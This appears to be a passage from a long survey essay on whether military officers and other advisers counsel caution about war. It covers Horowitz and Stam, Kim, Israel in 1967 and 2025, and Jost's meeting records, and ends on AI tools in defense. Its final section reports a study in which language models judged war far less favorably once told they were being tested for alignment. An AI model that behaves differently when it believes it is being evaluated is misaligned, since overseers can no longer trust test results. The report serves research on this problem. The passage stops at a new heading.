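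Research on individuals gives no clear reason to expect combat to make people cautious. Horowitz and Stam cite laboratory work in which frightening experiences made people less willing to take risks. But they also cite a study of villages in Burundi, where people exposed to fighting became more willing to take risks, and more altruistic. In a survey of retired American officers, those who had seen combat were less sensitive to risk than their colleagues but approved of force in fewer situations.

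The lesson people draw from fighting in a war may also depend on whether their side won. In Horowitz and Stam's analysis of wars, leaders who had served on the winning side of an earlier war had about two and a half times the odds of starting a new one. They suggest that Colin Powell's doubts about limited interventions came from serving in a war that went badly. If so, the caution of American officers in the 1990s may have come more from Vietnam than from combat in general, and officers who fought in a quick victory might give bolder advice.

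Horowitz and Stam argue from two American surveys that combat changes opinions, but neither survey is strong evidence for this. The first followed people who were in their last year of high school in 1965. In 1982, those who had served without going to Vietnam were the most supportive of an active American foreign policy, with an average score of 4.02, compared with 3.84 for those who had deployed there. Horowitz and Stam call this difference significant, but it is smaller than its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The question was also about foreign policy in general, and many people want an active foreign policy without wanting more wars.

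The second survey, from 2003, asked whether respondents would support an intervention in Iran that cost 5,000 casualties. About 21 percent of those who had never served said yes, as did 29 percent of those who had served without combat and 25 percent of combat veterans. The order matches the theory, but the sample included only 80 combat veterans, too few to distinguish 25 percent from 29. In many of the survey's other scenarios, the two groups of veterans did not differ significantly.

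It is also hard to separate the effect of military service on people (socialisation) from the kind of people who join (self-selection). Horowitz and Stam argue that self-selection is a minor problem. They cite twin studies and experiments in which experiences changed people's personality and attitude to risk. They also cite evidence that Americans enlist for many reasons, with education benefits high on the list, and that enlistment varies with cash bonuses and unemployment. This evidence mostly concerns ordinary recruits, but the officers who advise presidents have usually served for decades and won every promotion. Because the military selects among its officers throughout their careers, generals might differ from the general population even if recruits did not.

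Researchers could separate selection from the effects of service by questioning the same people before they joined and again at each stage of their careers. If future generals already differed from their classmates as cadets, selection would be the better explanation. A draft lottery offers another test because chance decides who serves, but the effects of a few years as a conscript would reveal little about the effects of 30 years as an officer.

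### Veterans in Congress

Studies of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan suggest that military experience may affect how people respond to a war more than whether they favour it. *Military Experience and Casualty Sensitivity in Elite Discourse* (2025), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examines whether members of Congress turned against those wars as people from their own communities died. Presenting the research, the political scientist Michael Kenwick described a computer analysis of 36,456 congressional speeches from 2001 to 2014. Members who had never served began to speak more negatively about the wars when their constituents suffered casualties, but veterans did not. On average, veterans were neither more hawkish nor more dovish in tone than their colleagues.

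Kenwick's explanation is that both veterans and other people regard veterans as experts on war, and experts are slower to change their minds. A veteran who supported the war in 2003 already expected soldiers to die, so he learned little from a death in his district. This steadiness can work for or against restraint, because it protects a leader from abandoning a sound operation after a bad week but may also prolong a failing one. The theory of military conservatism predicts a different kind of caution, which should have made veterans more doubtful from the start.

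A direct test of the difference between the groups would strengthen the result. Veterans were a minority in Congress, so estimates for them are less precise, and a modest response to casualties would be harder to detect. Veterans may also avoid sounding shaken by losses in public speeches, even if they are.

However, *Out of the Service, Into the House* found that in votes from the same period, representatives with military experience were more likely to support closer congressional oversight of the wars, including better access to information and limits on deploying troops. Party loyalty did not explain this. Both findings could be true, since a representative may speak about a war in the same tone as everyone else and still want tighter control over how the government runs it. The officers in the Triangle Institute's survey similarly wanted a say in exit strategies and rules of engagement.

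Party loyalty can still hide what veterans think. In March 2026, The Republic reported that veterans from both parties in Congress had deep reservations about entering the war with Iran, and that many drew on their own experience of fighting after 2001. But the first votes divided Congress mostly along party lines. The administration included veterans of Iraq, among them Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth, so service in the same war had not led everyone to the same view.

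### Fear of the consequences

Sechser's explanation is that officers hold back because they fear punishment if an operation fails. A calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a general would gain 5 from a successful operation, in promotion and prestige, and lose 3 from a failed one. He gains on average if the chance of success is above 3/8, or 37.5 percent. Now suppose that civilians will dismiss him after a failure, which raises his loss to 9. He will now favour the operation only if its chance of success is above 9/14, or about 64 percent, even though his training and memories haven't changed.

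In Feaver's model, civilians punish officers for shirking, but here they punish failure, even by an officer who did what they wanted. This can make officers too cautious. If the civilians would accept a 50 percent chance of success, the general in the example will argue against operations they would have approved, and he has a motive to understate the odds.

To test the explanation, *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?* compared states rather than individual officers. The higher rate of conflict under military governments fits Sechser's explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. In a state with strong civilian control, civilians decide whether to fight, so if they are less warlike than generals, the state will start fewer conflicts even if its generals often recommend war. The data therefore don't show whether oversight changed the officers' advice or merely allowed civilians to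 ignore it. A leader who stopped listening to officers would lose a source of caution only if oversight had made their advice more cautious.

Comparing officers' advice before and after a change in oversight would provide better evidence. If civilian oversight makes officers cautious, generals who stay in their posts when a country moves from military to civilian rule should give more cautious advice as soon as they expect punishment for failure. If advice changed only when a new generation of officers took over, that would suggest training or recruitment mattered more.

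### Military regimes and dangerous neighbours

Later studies compared kinds of dictatorship, to avoid confusing the effects of military rule with those of lacking democracy. They often use four types: juntas, in which officers rule as a group; strongman regimes, in which one officer dominates; machines, which are run by a party; and boss regimes, in which a civilian rules without effective limits.

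Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, summarises three influential studies that found military regimes more prone to conflict. Brian Lai and Dan Slater argued that military rulers lack a party to keep them in power, so they use foreign conflicts to win support at home. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans pointed out that military dictators often face prison or death after losing office, which makes them less willing to accept a peaceful bargain that might weaken them. Only Jessica Weeks attributed the pattern to officers' training, which she thought led them to see threats everywhere and to treat force as a normal response. She also stressed the importance of whether anyone around the leader could punish him for mistakes. On the first two accounts, a military regime's belligerence comes from the ruler's insecurity, so it is weak evidence of how officers would advise an elected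 president.

General Leopoldo Galtieri took over Argentina's military junta in December 1981, and Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands less than four months later. In *Trigger-happy?*, Siverson and Johnson (2016) tested whether military rulers typically act this quickly by measuring how long new leaders waited before starting their first dispute. Their study covered leaders who took office between 1946 and 1999, including 104 whom all three earlier classifications listed as military rulers. At any given point in office, military rulers who had not yet started a violent dispute were 2.3 times as likely to start one as other leaders who had not. They were no quicker than other leaders to start disputes that stayed nonviolent.

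Kim objects that dangerous neighbours could produce both military rule and war. A country with a contested border builds a large army and gives it money and independence, which makes it easier for the army to take power. The same border gives any government, military or civilian, more occasions to fight. Kim found that juntas were two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with territorial rivals as in countries with no rivals, depending on how he measured rivalry. The other kinds of dictatorship showed no such pattern.

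He then compared how often different governments started disputes between 1946 and 2000. The table converts his estimates into odds relative to a democracy. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a gap between juntas and party dictatorships at least as large as the one he found.

| What the analysis adjusts for | Junta | Party dictatorship | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
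| Power, alliances, borders and trade | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2% |
| The same, plus territorial rivalries | 1.7 | 1.3 | 19% |
| The same, plus all rivalries | 1.3 | 1.4 | 80% |

Kim describes this as the disappearance of military belligerence, but the result in the second row is less decisive. Adjusting for territorial rivalries reduced the gap by about 40 percent, and the remaining gap was too uncertain to count as evidence either way. The gap vanished only after he adjusted for every kind of rivalry or, in separate models, for lasting differences between pairs of countries.

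Kim's adjustment for rivalry may also remove some of the effect he was trying to measure. One of his two measures counts two states as rivals if they have had at least three militarized disputes over the same issues. If generals start those disputes, the adjustment treats their own behaviour as an outside condition. Kim acknowledges that military rulers may create rivalries but leaves the question to later research.

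His better evidence comes from dividing disputes by subject. Military regimes started more disputes than party dictatorships only when territory was at stake. If officers simply liked using force, their regimes should have started more disputes of every kind. A defender of the militarism thesis could reply that officers care especially about territory because defending it is their job, but it is harder to explain why a general bias towards force would appear only in territorial disputes.

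Siverson and Johnson's results do not settle the disagreement. The two researchers also adjusted for rivalry, borders and region, and still found that military rulers of weak states were nearly 1.8 times as likely as other leaders to start a violent dispute at any given point. But their rivalry measure records whether a leader's first dispute was with a rival, so it counts every leader who never started a dispute as having no rival, and it does not measure how dangerous the country's neighbours were. Their comparison group also includes leaders of democracies, whereas Kim's main question was whether generals are more warlike than civilian dictators.

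The classifications are unreliable. In the years both lists cover, Weeks counted 105 junta leaders while Lai and Slater counted 50, and only 16 leaders appeared on both. This disagreement may help explain why *Civil-Military Relations and Heterogeneity in Foreign Military Force* (2026) still describes the findings across countries as mixed.

Kim's most consistent result was that bosses, civilian rulers whom nobody around them can restrain, started disputes more often than any other kind of ruler, at about three times the rate of democracies. The result held after all his adjustments. Civilian rule alone therefore does not guarantee restraint. This broadens the oversight explanation, since fear of the consequences may restrain presidents and party leaders as well as generals.

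### When civilian control makes force easier

The Israeli scholar Yagil Levy argues in *How Civilian Control May Breed the Use of Force* (2017) that strong civilian control can lead to more force when a country's political culture is already militaristic and an outside event acts as a trigger. Civilian control then makes force seem legitimate, and people debate it less.

He describes three ways this can happen. When civilians keep the military out of politics, its advice looks like neutral expertise, which makes it hard to challenge. Civilian control also makes the public less willing to accept sacrifice, so leaders inflate threats and promise ambitious results to justify the losses. Finally, it encourages a move to a smaller volunteer force that relies on technology, which leaves most citizens with little personal stake in military policy.

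Levy examines the argument in the United States, Israel and Russia. These cases show that the argument is plausible, but not how often it holds. It is compatible with Sechser's finding, because civilian control could reduce conflict on average but make it easier in countries that meet Levy's conditions. The two also describe effects on different people, as oversight might make generals more careful about what they recommend and the public less careful about what it approves.

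### Israel in 1967 and 2025

Israel's generals pressed for war in 1967 and resisted a larger operation in 2025. In both years Israel was a democracy whose cabinet had the legal authority to overrule them, so the contrast helps test explanations based on fixed features of officers or institutions.

In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai Peninsula, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol, who was also the defence minister, wanted to give American diplomacy more time, and his cabinet was evenly split. On 28 May he met the general staff, and several generals told him angrily that waiting was dangerous. They were confident of winning but thought that each day of delay would let Egypt strengthen its positions and lead to more Israeli deaths. A few days later Eshkol gave up the defence ministry to Moshe Dayan,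 a former chief of staff. The cabinet voted for war on 4 June, and Israel attacked the next morning.

In August 2025, nearly two years into the war in Gaza, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's security cabinet approved a plan to take Gaza City. Israeli media reported that the chief of staff, Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir, had opposed the plan and preferred to surround the city. He warned that the plan would endanger the surviving hostages and exhaust the army's reservists. The army called up tens of thousands of reservists and began its ground assault in September.

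Both cases reverse the usual American pattern, since the generals were eager to start a war and reluctant to escalate one. Combat experience cannot explain why the generals' preferences changed between the two cases. Many of the generals who confronted Eshkol had fought in 1948, when Israel lost about 1 percent of its population, and they still wanted to attack. In 2025 Netanyahu, who had been wounded as a commando, wanted the larger operation. Military service in general cannot explain the change either, because the officers had served in both cases.

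Civilian oversight explains the difference between 1967 and 2025 somewhat better. Eshkol was politically weak in 1967, and much of the public trusted the army more than it trusted him, so the generals had little to fear from him. By 2025 the army's commanders knew what it was like to be blamed for a failure, because Hamas had attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. But fear of blame could also have made the generals of 1967 cautious, since losing a war would have threatened the country's survival. They were bold because they expected to win, an exception Huntington allowed.

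The 2025 decision partly supports Levy, because civilian control worked as it should and resulted in more force. But his first mechanism, in which nobody challenges the military's professional opinion, did not operate, because the cabinet rejected that opinion.

The military situation accounts for most of the change in the generals' advice. In 1967 striking first offered a large advantage that might not last. In 2025 Hamas was already badly weakened, and an assault on a crowded city could not rely on surprise. Their different responsibilities help explain why generals and ministers looking at the same facts disagreed, which the situation alone cannot explain. Both times, the generals concentrated on the harm the decision would bring to the army and the people it was trying to protect. This was a reason to attack early in 1967 and to hold back in 2025. Eshkol also had to think about American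 support, and Netanyahu about coalition partners who wanted the war to continue.

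## How much do advisers change what leaders decide?

Israel's generals got the war they wanted in 1967, but their successor could not stop the assault on Gaza City in 2025. Advisers can influence a leader through counsel, by changing the leader's mind with facts, an interpretation of the situation or a recommendation. They can also make a decision politically damaging by leaking, resigning or testifying against it, even if the leader still thinks it is right. A human or machine staff that never leaked, resigned or testified could still influence a leader through counsel.

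### Hawks and doves in the room

The most detailed evidence about the advice leaders receive comes from Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*. They collected records of 2,685 meetings between 1947 and 1988 in which American presidents from Truman to Reagan discussed foreign policy with their advisers. About 29 percent were formal meetings of the National Security Council, and the rest were informal. In all, 1,134 people spoke.

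The researchers compared three views of how presidents and their advisers decide. If the international situation dictates what states do, it should not matter who the president and advisers are. If presidents impose their own views, only the president's hawkishness should matter. If presidents need help making sense of uncertain situations, their advisers' hawkishness should matter too.

To test these views, the researchers needed a measure of hawkishness that did not come from the positions people took in the meetings. They used Cold War surveys in which members of the foreign policy elite had answered 15 questions on topics such as containing communism by force and whether the American effort in Vietnam had been too limited. They modeled how the answers varied with party, education, decade of birth, military and combat experience, and other biographical facts, then used the model to estimate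 a hawkishness score for every president and adviser in the records.

These scores describe types of people rather than individuals, so two officials with the same biographical facts get the same score even if one is a famous hawk. Such errors usually make a real effect harder to detect. The method also helps explain why chairmen of the Joint Chiefs generally score as more hawkish than secretaries of state, although many chiefs have opposed particular wars. The survey questions measured general attitudes to force, and an officer may think that force often works but would fail in Bosnia. General Ridgway's opposition to intervening in Indochina would not have lowered his score.

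People's statements in the meetings fit their hawkishness scores. Hawks talked more about threats and violence, while doves talked more about diplomacy and the adversary's point of view. In a sample of 425 meetings, speakers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 percent more likely than those at the 20th to recommend coercion or conflict. Presidents seem to have wanted advice. In another sample, they asked others for information or an opinion in about a third of their contributions, and 64 percent of the meetings included some disagreement.

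The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual and 248 cooperative. When Jost and colleagues weighted advisers by how much they spoke, the expected number of conflictual decisions was more than three times as high with the most hawkish group as with the most dovish. The president's own hawkishness had no systematic effect.

That tripling compares the two extremes of the range. Effects multiply in this kind of model, so a shift of a quarter of the range would raise the expected number of conflictual decisions by about a third. The average was roughly one conflictual decision for every four meetings, so this smaller shift would add about one more for every 12 meetings. A conflictual decision could be anything from a threat to an attack, so most of the evidence is not about going to war.

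### Would the presidents have done it anyway?

In 1965 President Johnson excluded his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, from discussions of Vietnam after Humphrey opposed escalation. This left Johnson with a more hawkish group of advisers. A researcher who compared the group's views with the decision to escalate might conclude that the advisers had influenced Johnson, although he had helped to choose a group that agreed with him.

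Presidents can shape the advice they get by appointing people who agree with them or inviting only those people to meetings. Hawks may also speak more when a recent attack has already made a tough response likely. Jost and colleagues tried to rule out these explanations by comparing meetings within the same administration, which removes the effect of any constant preference the president had. They also adjusted for the subjects discussed, recent disputes, and how many people attended from the military and each department. Between 82 and 96 percent of the variation in hawkishness was within administrations, which would be surprising if hawkish presidents hired only hawks.

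Another check leaves out the meetings and compares the average hawkishness of the National Security Council's principal members in each month with American involvement in militarized disputes. These members hold their seats because of their offices, so a president cannot drop them by changing an invitation list. The United States was still involved in more disputes in months when these members were more hawkish on average.

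These checks reduce the problem but don't remove it. Adjusting for the subject means comparing one meeting on Vietnam with another, but the president may have privately made up his mind before one of them. He may also replace a senior official because he is changing policy. Better evidence would come from turnover unrelated to policy, such as Secretary of State John Foster Dulles's resignation because of illness in 1959, but such cases are rare.

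The result for presidents is less certain than the result for advisers because it is based on only eight people, so one unusual president could hide a real pattern. Jost and colleagues acknowledge this. Who is president can still matter, since presidents choose which advisers to appoint and listen to.

The researchers expect their account to apply less well where a leader can severely punish advisers for disagreeing, as in personal dictatorships. It may also fail where advisers have no access to the leader or the leader is extremely closed-minded. Milder punishments could have the same effect to a lesser degree, which is one reason the dismissals of American officers during the Iran war of 2026 matter.

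### What diplomats and defence officials know

Advisers may also influence decisions through what they know, regardless of their attitude to force. The political scientist Graham Allison popularised the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". On this view, diplomats favour diplomacy and defence officials favour force because those policies serve their departments.

In *Informing the Leader*, Schub (2022) compared the positions that civilian officials in the State and Defense departments took in 61 Cold War crises, from the Eisenhower through the Carter administration. He left out officers in uniform. The Defense officials were more aggressive in 18 crises, the State officials in 15, and the two groups took similar positions in 28. The difference between 18 and 15 could easily be due to chance. The secretary of defense approved of bombing Cambodia in 1969 while the secretary of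 state opposed it, but in 1972 the secretary of state approved of bombing industrial sites around Hanoi and Haiphong and the secretary of defense opposed it.

The Defense and State departments did differ in the information they gave the president. Schub used a computer to classify what officials said as mainly military or mainly political. Military information included the size, quality and location of the adversary's forces. Political information included how united the adversary was, how much it would endure, and whether winning on the battlefield would achieve the political goal. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, Defense officials compared air strikes with mining North Korean harbours. State officials discussed how the Soviet Union would react and how North Korea would respond to diplomacy.

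Political facts are usually harder to establish, because an aerial photograph can show tanks but not whether people will obey a new government. So State officials used about 12 percent more words that express uncertainty. Before the United States intervened in the Dominican Republic in 1965, Defense officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the country, but a State official warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were still uncertain.

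Schub attributes this difference to diplomats talking about more uncertain subjects and to their expertise, which helps them recognise what they do not know. The evidence for the effect of subject is reasonable, but the evidence for expertise is thin, because its estimated effect is only about a third of the standard error. Counting words like "possibility" measures how often officials hedge, not whether their doubts are justified.

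A leader who hears only military information can make a serious mistake even if all of it is true. Suppose he wants to install a stable, friendly government in a rival's capital. He values that outcome at 100 and the losses from a war at 10. His army has a 95 percent chance of winning, but a victory has only a 50 percent chance of producing such a government. War is then worth 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 − 10, or 37.5. If nobody raises the political question and he assumes that victory guarantees such a government, he will value the war at 85. He will then reject concessions worth 60, which he would have accepted if he had known both probabilities.

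In *Wars of ignorance*, Schub (2025) argues that leaders consistently silence diplomats and so become falsely certain about how a war will unfold. He thinks diplomats help keep the peace by informing leaders, not by being doves. But accurate political information can make war look more attractive, for example if diplomats report that an enemy government is about to collapse. Schub accepts in an earlier article that a diplomat who sees an adversary's resolve weakening may recommend force. Hearing from diplomats will therefore prevent wars on balance only if leaders without their advice are usually too optimistic about the politics of a war.

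### Iraq in 2003

Schub introduces his theory with a question President George W. Bush reportedly asked when coalition forces reached Basra in 2003: "why aren't they cheering?" The administration was right that its army would quickly defeat Iraq's, and Baghdad fell within three weeks of the invasion. But officials underestimated Iraq's sectarian divisions and public hostility to the American presence, and overestimated the country's ability to govern itself after Saddam Hussein.

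The State Department had the most expertise on these subjects, but Bush sidelined it in January 2003 by giving the Defense Department responsibility for postwar planning. The way he decided to invade may also have discouraged objections. *Decision Making, Intelligence, and the Iraq War* (Pfiffner 2008) contrasts it with the decision to attack the Taliban and al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, which Bush made after deliberating with his national security team. The decision on Iraq seemed to be spread over a year or more, so an adviser who opposed the invasion may never have had an obvious meeting at which to say so.

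However, Bush did hear some warnings. Colin Powell, by then secretary of state, told him privately in August 2002 that he would be responsible for Iraq after an invasion. The best-known public warning about a political problem came from an officer, General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff. He told a Senate committee in February 2003 that occupying Iraq might take several hundred thousand soldiers, partly because of its ethnic tensions. Paul Wolfowitz, the civilian deputy secretary of defense, called such estimates "wildly off the mark".

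Schub's theory also does not explain the error at the centre of the case for war. The administration claimed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. That claim was about military capabilities, which are supposed to be easier to get information about. The State Department's intelligence bureau disputed the claim that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, so listening to the department more might have helped, but the bureau did not reject the whole case about weapons. The silencing of diplomats therefore better explains why the administration was unprepared for the occupation than why Bush invaded. If he had understood the political risks, he might have decided not to invade, or he might have invaded with a larger force and a better plan.

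### Why leaders accept poor information

In *Bureaucracies at War*, Jost extends the argument about information to other countries. By his count, states have failed to achieve their goals in more than half of the international crises they have initiated since the Second World War. He attributes many of these miscalculations to the rules governing how leaders deal with their diplomats, defence officials and intelligence agencies.

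In what Jost calls integrated institutions, officials have regular access to the leader and can see one another's information, so each agency can correct the others. In siloed institutions, officials also have access to the leader, but the agencies share little information, so their mistakes go unchallenged. Fragmented institutions keep officials away from the leader's decisions, which gives them little reason to gather information or speak honestly.

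Pakistan in the 1990s had the features of a siloed system. A cabinet committee let officials brief the prime minister, but below that level they had few ways to share what they knew with each other. In 1999 Pakistani forces crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil, in Kashmir. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif did not expect a strong diplomatic response, though Pakistan's diplomats knew that other countries were unlikely to tolerate the operation. Sharif has since said that the army did not tell him what it was doing. If that is true, better rules for sharing information would not have helped unless the generals had obeyed them.

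Leaders have a reason to keep such rules. Well-informed officials with access to power can use what they know to oppose a leader in public or, in some countries, to remove him. Jost argues that leaders tend to choose integrated institutions only when they think a well-informed bureaucracy doesn't threaten them. Otherwise they may accept a greater risk of blundering into war in return for more security in office.

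### The price of overruling a general

Survey experiments give some idea of how much officers can hurt a president by publicly opposing a use of force. *Listening to the Generals* (Golby, Dropp and Feaver, 2013) found that Americans' support for using force abroad fell by 7 percentage points when they learned that military leaders opposed it, enough to turn a narrow majority into a minority. Support rose by only 3 points when they learned that military leaders favoured it. The effect was strongest among Republicans.

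*Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp 2018) reports a larger set of experiments by the same researchers, with nearly 12,000 completed interviews, and again finds that military opposition had more effect than support. It concludes that officers' views affect public opinion mainly by changing how legitimate a mission seems, and less by changing how likely people think it is to succeed. The stronger effect of opposition resembles Betts's finding that American officers had the most influence over interventions when they opposed them. Presidents may therefore have more reason to avoid a general's public opposition than to seek his endorsement.

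People in these experiments heard the military's view without the competing claims they would hear in a real political debate. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, ran nine experiments on issues including climate change, China's rise and the use of force. On some issues any expert could shift opinion, even one from the other party, while on others only messages attributed to a party had an effect. They expected polarisation to cause this difference. A general's objection may therefore do a president little political harm if voters already judge the war by party.

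The public also seems to care what ordinary soldiers think. In online experiments in France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States, about 7,600 people read news stories about a planned operation. Most stories quoted a soldier or officer who had joined out of patriotism or duty, or because he needed the money or had no better option. Readers tended to assume the patriotic ones approved of the mission. Support for the operation was 0.8 to 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale among people who thought the soldier was very likely to approve than among those who thought he was very unlikely to.

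Those figures probably overstate the effect of soldiers' views. The researchers randomly assigned the soldier's reason for joining, which had only a small effect on support. They did not randomly assign readers' beliefs about whether he approved, and some readers may have assumed that he agreed with them. If the effect is real, politicians can also exploit it by praising soldiers as selfless patriots, which could make the public more comfortable with sending them to fight.

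Presidents often try to win over the military before any disagreement becomes public. The political scientist Stefano Recchia argues that reluctant generals are one reason American presidents seek approval from the United Nations or NATO. Generals worry that their troops will have to run an occupation alone, and international approval makes it more likely that other countries will share the work and eventually take over. In 1994, for example, the Clinton administration obtained Security Council authorisation before sending troops to Haiti, and handed the mission to the United Nations the following March. This fits Recchia's argument, but a president may also want international approval to persuade Congress and other influential people.

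Public opinion may also influence the advice officers give. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises*, examines whether unelected officials consider public opinion when they advise on force. In 1954, doubts about public support contributed to American officers' advice against a limited war in Indochina. A leader who receives such advice may count public opinion twice, once when he reads the polls and again in advice he takes to be purely military. Officers can avoid this by telling the leader how much of their objection is military and how much is political.

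### Loyal advisers and independent ones

A leader who wants useful advice but fears public opposition has to decide what kind of adviser to appoint. In *Foreign Policy Appointments*, Malis (2023) models this choice formally. Advisers in the model can be more or less hawkish, and they can be either loyal, meaning unlikely to criticise the leader in public, or independent.

In the model, a foreign rival decides whether to challenge the country, and the leader decides whether to fight back. A moderate leader wants to fight only when it serves the national interest, while an extreme dove never wants to fight and an extreme hawk always does. Voters and the rival know the leader's party but not whether he is an extremist. The adviser knows whether fighting is worthwhile and tells the leader privately. An adviser who disagrees with the leader's decision may resign, and voters then judge the leader.

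A hawkish adviser can help a moderate leader by discouraging a rival's challenges. Suppose fighting back is worthwhile in half of all crises. A leader who follows an unbiased adviser fights in half of them. If there is a 20 percent chance that the adviser recommends fighting regardless of the facts, the leader fights in 60 percent. This makes the rival less inclined to challenge him, but in 10 percent of crises the leader will fight when he should not.

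The threat works only if the leader would follow this advice. Suppose the leader's judgment is right 70 percent of the time and he thinks he should not fight, but the adviser tells him to fight. The adviser then has a 68 percent chance of being right, so the leader should follow the advice. If the leader's judgment is right 90 percent of the time, the adviser's chance of being right falls to 36 percent, and the leader should ignore the advice. Malis therefore expects experienced leaders to have less use for biased advisers. But Jost and colleagues found in the Cold War records that hawkish advisers had as much influence on experienced presidents as on inexperienced ones.

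Loyalty involves a different trade-off. Suppose voters think a leader from the dovish party is 60 percent likely to be a moderate and 40 percent likely to be an extreme dove. The leader's adviser is unbiased. An extreme dove values staying in office one and a half times as much as getting his way on policy, and the leader's chance of re-election equals the probability voters assign to his being a moderate. The table compares a fully loyal adviser with one who has a 40 percent chance of being willing to resign over a disagreement.

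| | Loyal adviser | Independent adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government fights back | 30% | 38% |
| A moderate leader's chance of re-election after a crisis | 71% | 64% |

With a loyal adviser, an extreme dove never fights, so fighting proves that a leader is a moderate. With an independent adviser, an extreme dove sometimes fights to avoid a damaging resignation by the adviser. This deters rivals, but voters then give a moderate less credit for fighting. A loyal adviser therefore helps a moderate dove at the election but leaves the country more open to challenge. Under a leader from the hawkish party, an independent adviser makes an extremist fight less often, which brings policy closer to what voters want but weakens deterrence. If leaders care little about re-election, an independent adviser doesn't change how an extremist behaves, and the adviser's decision not to resign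 can give a moderate political cover.

In this model, voters have reason to take a resignation seriously because an adviser who resigns gives up the chance to influence later decisions. That chance is worth more under a leader who listens, so resigning is a sign that the adviser thinks the leader doesn't. Malis compares two secretaries of defense. William Perry considered resigning over President Clinton's plans to enlarge NATO but stayed because Clinton had given him a fair hearing. James Mattis resigned in 2018 after President Trump refused to reconsider withdrawing troops from Syria.

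Few officials resign over decisions to use force. The Foreign Service Journal (2017) counts only three resignations of American diplomats directly related to the Iraq war, compared with hundreds during Vietnam. But the number of resignations is a poor measure of officials' influence, because an official whose threat to resign changes the leader's decision doesn't have to resign.

Robert McNamara was an unusually loyal secretary of defense. According to a passage that Malis quotes, he labelled his memoranda as draft recommendations and then revised them to match the president's decision, so that historians would find no disagreement between the two men. Studies that measure advisers' influence from written advice can therefore overstate it, because an adviser who revised his memoranda after the decision will appear to have persuaded the president.

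Appointments broadly fit the model's predictions. Between 1947 and 2023, Democratic presidents had a Republican secretary of defense for 17 of their 36 years in office, while Republican presidents never had a Democratic one. Malis also examined 50 other countries from 1966 to 2018. Leaders from dovish parties had a defence minister from a hawkish party 26 percent of the time, while leaders from hawkish parties had one from a dovish party 14 percent of the time. Leaders from dovish parties had a minister from their own party 54 percent of the time when they faced re-election within two years, compared with 43 percent at other times. Leaders from hawkish parties showed the same pattern.

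These figures do not show that leaders were thinking about deterrence or public criticism. A Democratic president may choose a Republican secretary of defense simply to avoid looking weak. In a coalition government, a hawkish party may hold the defense ministry because it made that a condition of joining.

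## How do current AI systems advise on the use of force?

Armed forces already use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for some staff work. In December 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, opened a platform called GenAI.mil to its civilians, contractors and military personnel. The platform began with a version of Google's Gemini, according to the War Department (2025). Arroyo (2025) reports in Lawfare that Defense Secretary Hegseth's memorandum described a tool for tasks such as writing documents and research, cleared for controlled unclassified information. In June 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office moved a search tool for department policies to the platform. By September, the platform had added versions of ChatGPT and Grok, according to the Air Force's Personnel Center.

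In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) sets out a project to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project is meant to speed up simulations, and the department also promises leading models to personnel at every level of classification.

AI has come closest to replacing military staff in targeting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and uses computer vision to help identify targets. With it, about 20 people in an American corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. American forces have reportedly used Maven extensively against Iran. Maven helps officers choose targets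 after others have decided to go to war.

An adviser on the use of force must decide which questions matter, judge conflicting reports, and take responsibility for the resulting estimate. Officers who use the chat tools still do this themselves, and the planning agents are part of a programme of "development and experimentation". A model can still influence a leader who never uses one, because an officer may include its summary or list of options in a memorandum.

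### Asking a model to start a war

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the decision to start a war. Each model played a national leader considering a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. Chupilkin gave the model analysts' forecasts of five things, each either low or high, and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how willing the leader was to order the war. Every model received each of the 32 combinations of forecasts ten times.

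The average answer was 20.7. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values, and the average fell to 7.3. All 20 models became less willing, with Gemini 3.1 Pro dropping from 26.8 to almost zero.

The table shows how much raising each forecast from low to high changed the answers, in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely a model's answers usually vary.

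| Forecast | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that mentions a test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | +1.14 | +0.79 |
| Civilian victims | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Domestic support | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| Military victims | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Economic cost | −0.29 | −0.08 |

With the ordinary prompt, soldiers' deaths had less than half as much effect as civilians' deaths, and only a little more than half as much as domestic support. Most explanations of officers' caution start from concern for their soldiers' lives, so these models' reasoning was closer to a politician's than a general's, possibly because the prompt gave them the role of a leader. Chupilkin (2025), *The Prompt War*, found similar priorities in an older model, GPT-4o mini, whose decisions to intervene abroad depended most on domestic support and the chance of victory.

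No people answered the same questions, so there is no human baseline for judging whether an average of 20.7 is cautious. The average also doesn't represent a 21 percent chance of war. The drop in scores with the test sentence is more informative, because it means that an obvious safety test can make a model look more reluctant to fight than it would be in use.

### Asking it to escalate

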